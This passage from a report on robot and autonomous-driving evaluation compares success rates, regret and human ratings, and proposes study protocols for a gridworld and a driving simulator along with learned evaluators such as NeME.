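| Putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects more or less common | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |

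For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would have required a budget of 500 runs. The fixed-sample formula gives about 445. Sequential testing saves many runs when one policy is clearly better, but detecting a small difference still takes many.

The two towel-folding policies were earlier and later versions from the same training run. From the earlier version to the later one, prediction error on held-out recordings fell by only 16%, while the success rate rose by 36 percentage points. Someone looking only at the error might have stopped training too soon.

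STEP handles only success-or-failure results, so ratings need a different test. With many policies, an evaluator can also save runs by choosing which pairs to compare. *RoboColosseum* prioritizes pairs whose order is still uncertain.

### A protocol for a gridworld

In a gridworld, an experimenter can know the person's reward function and so compute true regret. Trinh and colleagues did not report how regret compares with people's ratings. The following design would provide that comparison, and it needs about 90 participants to detect a 0.3-point difference between two stopping rules.

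1. Each participant describes what they want in words and then sets reward weights. The program shows them the best policy under those weights, and they adjust the weights until they accept it. This catches weights that would, for instance, make a collision cheaper than a few patches of dirt.
2. They teach one learner under each stopping rule, in random order and on different maps. The program records each demonstration, the learner's own bound on regret and the moment it stops.
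3. The experimenter adds two policies for each map, the best one and one with a known serious fault. Participants who cannot tell these apart are not providing useful ratings of the others.
4. On another day, participants watch all the policies in random order without labels. Every policy on a map starts from the same three cells: one chosen at random, one close to the goal and the one where the policies differ most.
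5. After each set of runs, they answer three questions: whether the learner reached the goal, how well it did what they wanted (from 1 to 7), and whether they would accept it. Then they choose between pairs of policies.
6. One policy in five appears twice, which shows how consistent each participant is.

When participants' judgments are compared with regret, the regret has to be calculated for the runs they watched. In the gridworld with two penalty cells, a hasty policy that keeps to the edge whenever it can has a regret of 16 when it starts from B1, but an average regret of less than 2 over the nine ordinary cells. A participant who has just watched the run from B1 is judging a run with a regret of 16.

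The main results would be the correlation between regret and rating within each participant, and two error rates: the share of policies that participants accepted despite normalised regret above the limit, and the share they rejected despite normalised regret below it. The experimenter should then interview participants about these rejected policies to find out whether the weights left something out.

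### A protocol for a driving simulator

With realistic driving, the experimenter can only estimate regret. Before the rides, each participant would compare about 40 pairs of short clips. The experimenter would fit a range of plausible reward functions to 30 of these choices and test how well they predict the other ten. If the predictions are no better than chance, that participant's estimated regret is worthless and the experimenter should exclude it from the analysis.

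Finding the best policy for every reward function would take too long, so regret can be measured against the best of the policies in the test. This understates true regret, because all of them may be bad. The clips must come from scenes not used in the rides, and the ratings must not be used to fit the reward functions. Otherwise the two measures would agree partly because they share data.

About 90 participants would each ride with four policies in each of the same three scenes. At two minutes per ride, that is 24 minutes per person and 36 hours in all. One scene could be ordinary traffic, one a van blocking the lane, where people are known to disagree with the rules, and one a situation missing from the training data. The four policies could be behaviour cloning, an interactively trained policy, a version of it adapted to the participant's own corrections, and one with a deliberate fault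 such as tailgating. Including the adapted version makes it possible to test whether a policy learned from participants, as well as whether they like it.

| Measure | Source |
|---|---|
| Estimated regret, with its range | The participant's earlier choices between clips |
| Route completion, collisions and traffic offences | Simulator logs, with 290 or more extra runs per policy |
| Displacement error | Recordings of human drivers in the same scenes |
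| Wish to take over | A button that participants press but that does not affect the car |
| Match to what the participant wanted, from 1 to 7 | A question after each ride |
| Willingness to ride again | A question after each ride |
| Preferred policy | Side-by-side replays at the end |

The button does nothing so that everyone experiences the same driving, and participants should know this. As in the gridworld, the policies are unlabeled and their order varies. The extra runs need no passengers, so they cost little.

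### Replacing the judges with a program

After such a study, a developer could train a program to predict the ratings and use it on later policies. NeME, the Neural Meta Evaluator, is an early version of this idea. In *Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction*, Tiezzi, Apicella and colleagues (2025) recorded 160 minutes of an operator controlling a humanoid robot through behaviours such as waving, shaking hands and receiving objects. People labelled the behaviours, and a neural network learned to recognise them from the robot's joint movements. To evaluate a policy, the researchers feed it recorded camera images and count how often the network recognises the policy's movements as the correct behaviour.

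The results matched success rates on the real robot better than the alternatives tested did. But a handshake can be recognisable and still be too rough. The test is also open-loop. Vision-language models can judge more than movement, although in driving they did little better than chance without special training.

Besides the labels it is trained on, any such program needs human judgements of whole policies to validate it. If it is tested on 20 policies and its scores correlate at 0.8 with people's, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92. With 50 policies, the range is 0.67 to 0.88. The test should include some policies unlike any in the program's training data. People should also keep rating a sample of new policies, because developers will select the ones the program scores highly, including any it overrates.
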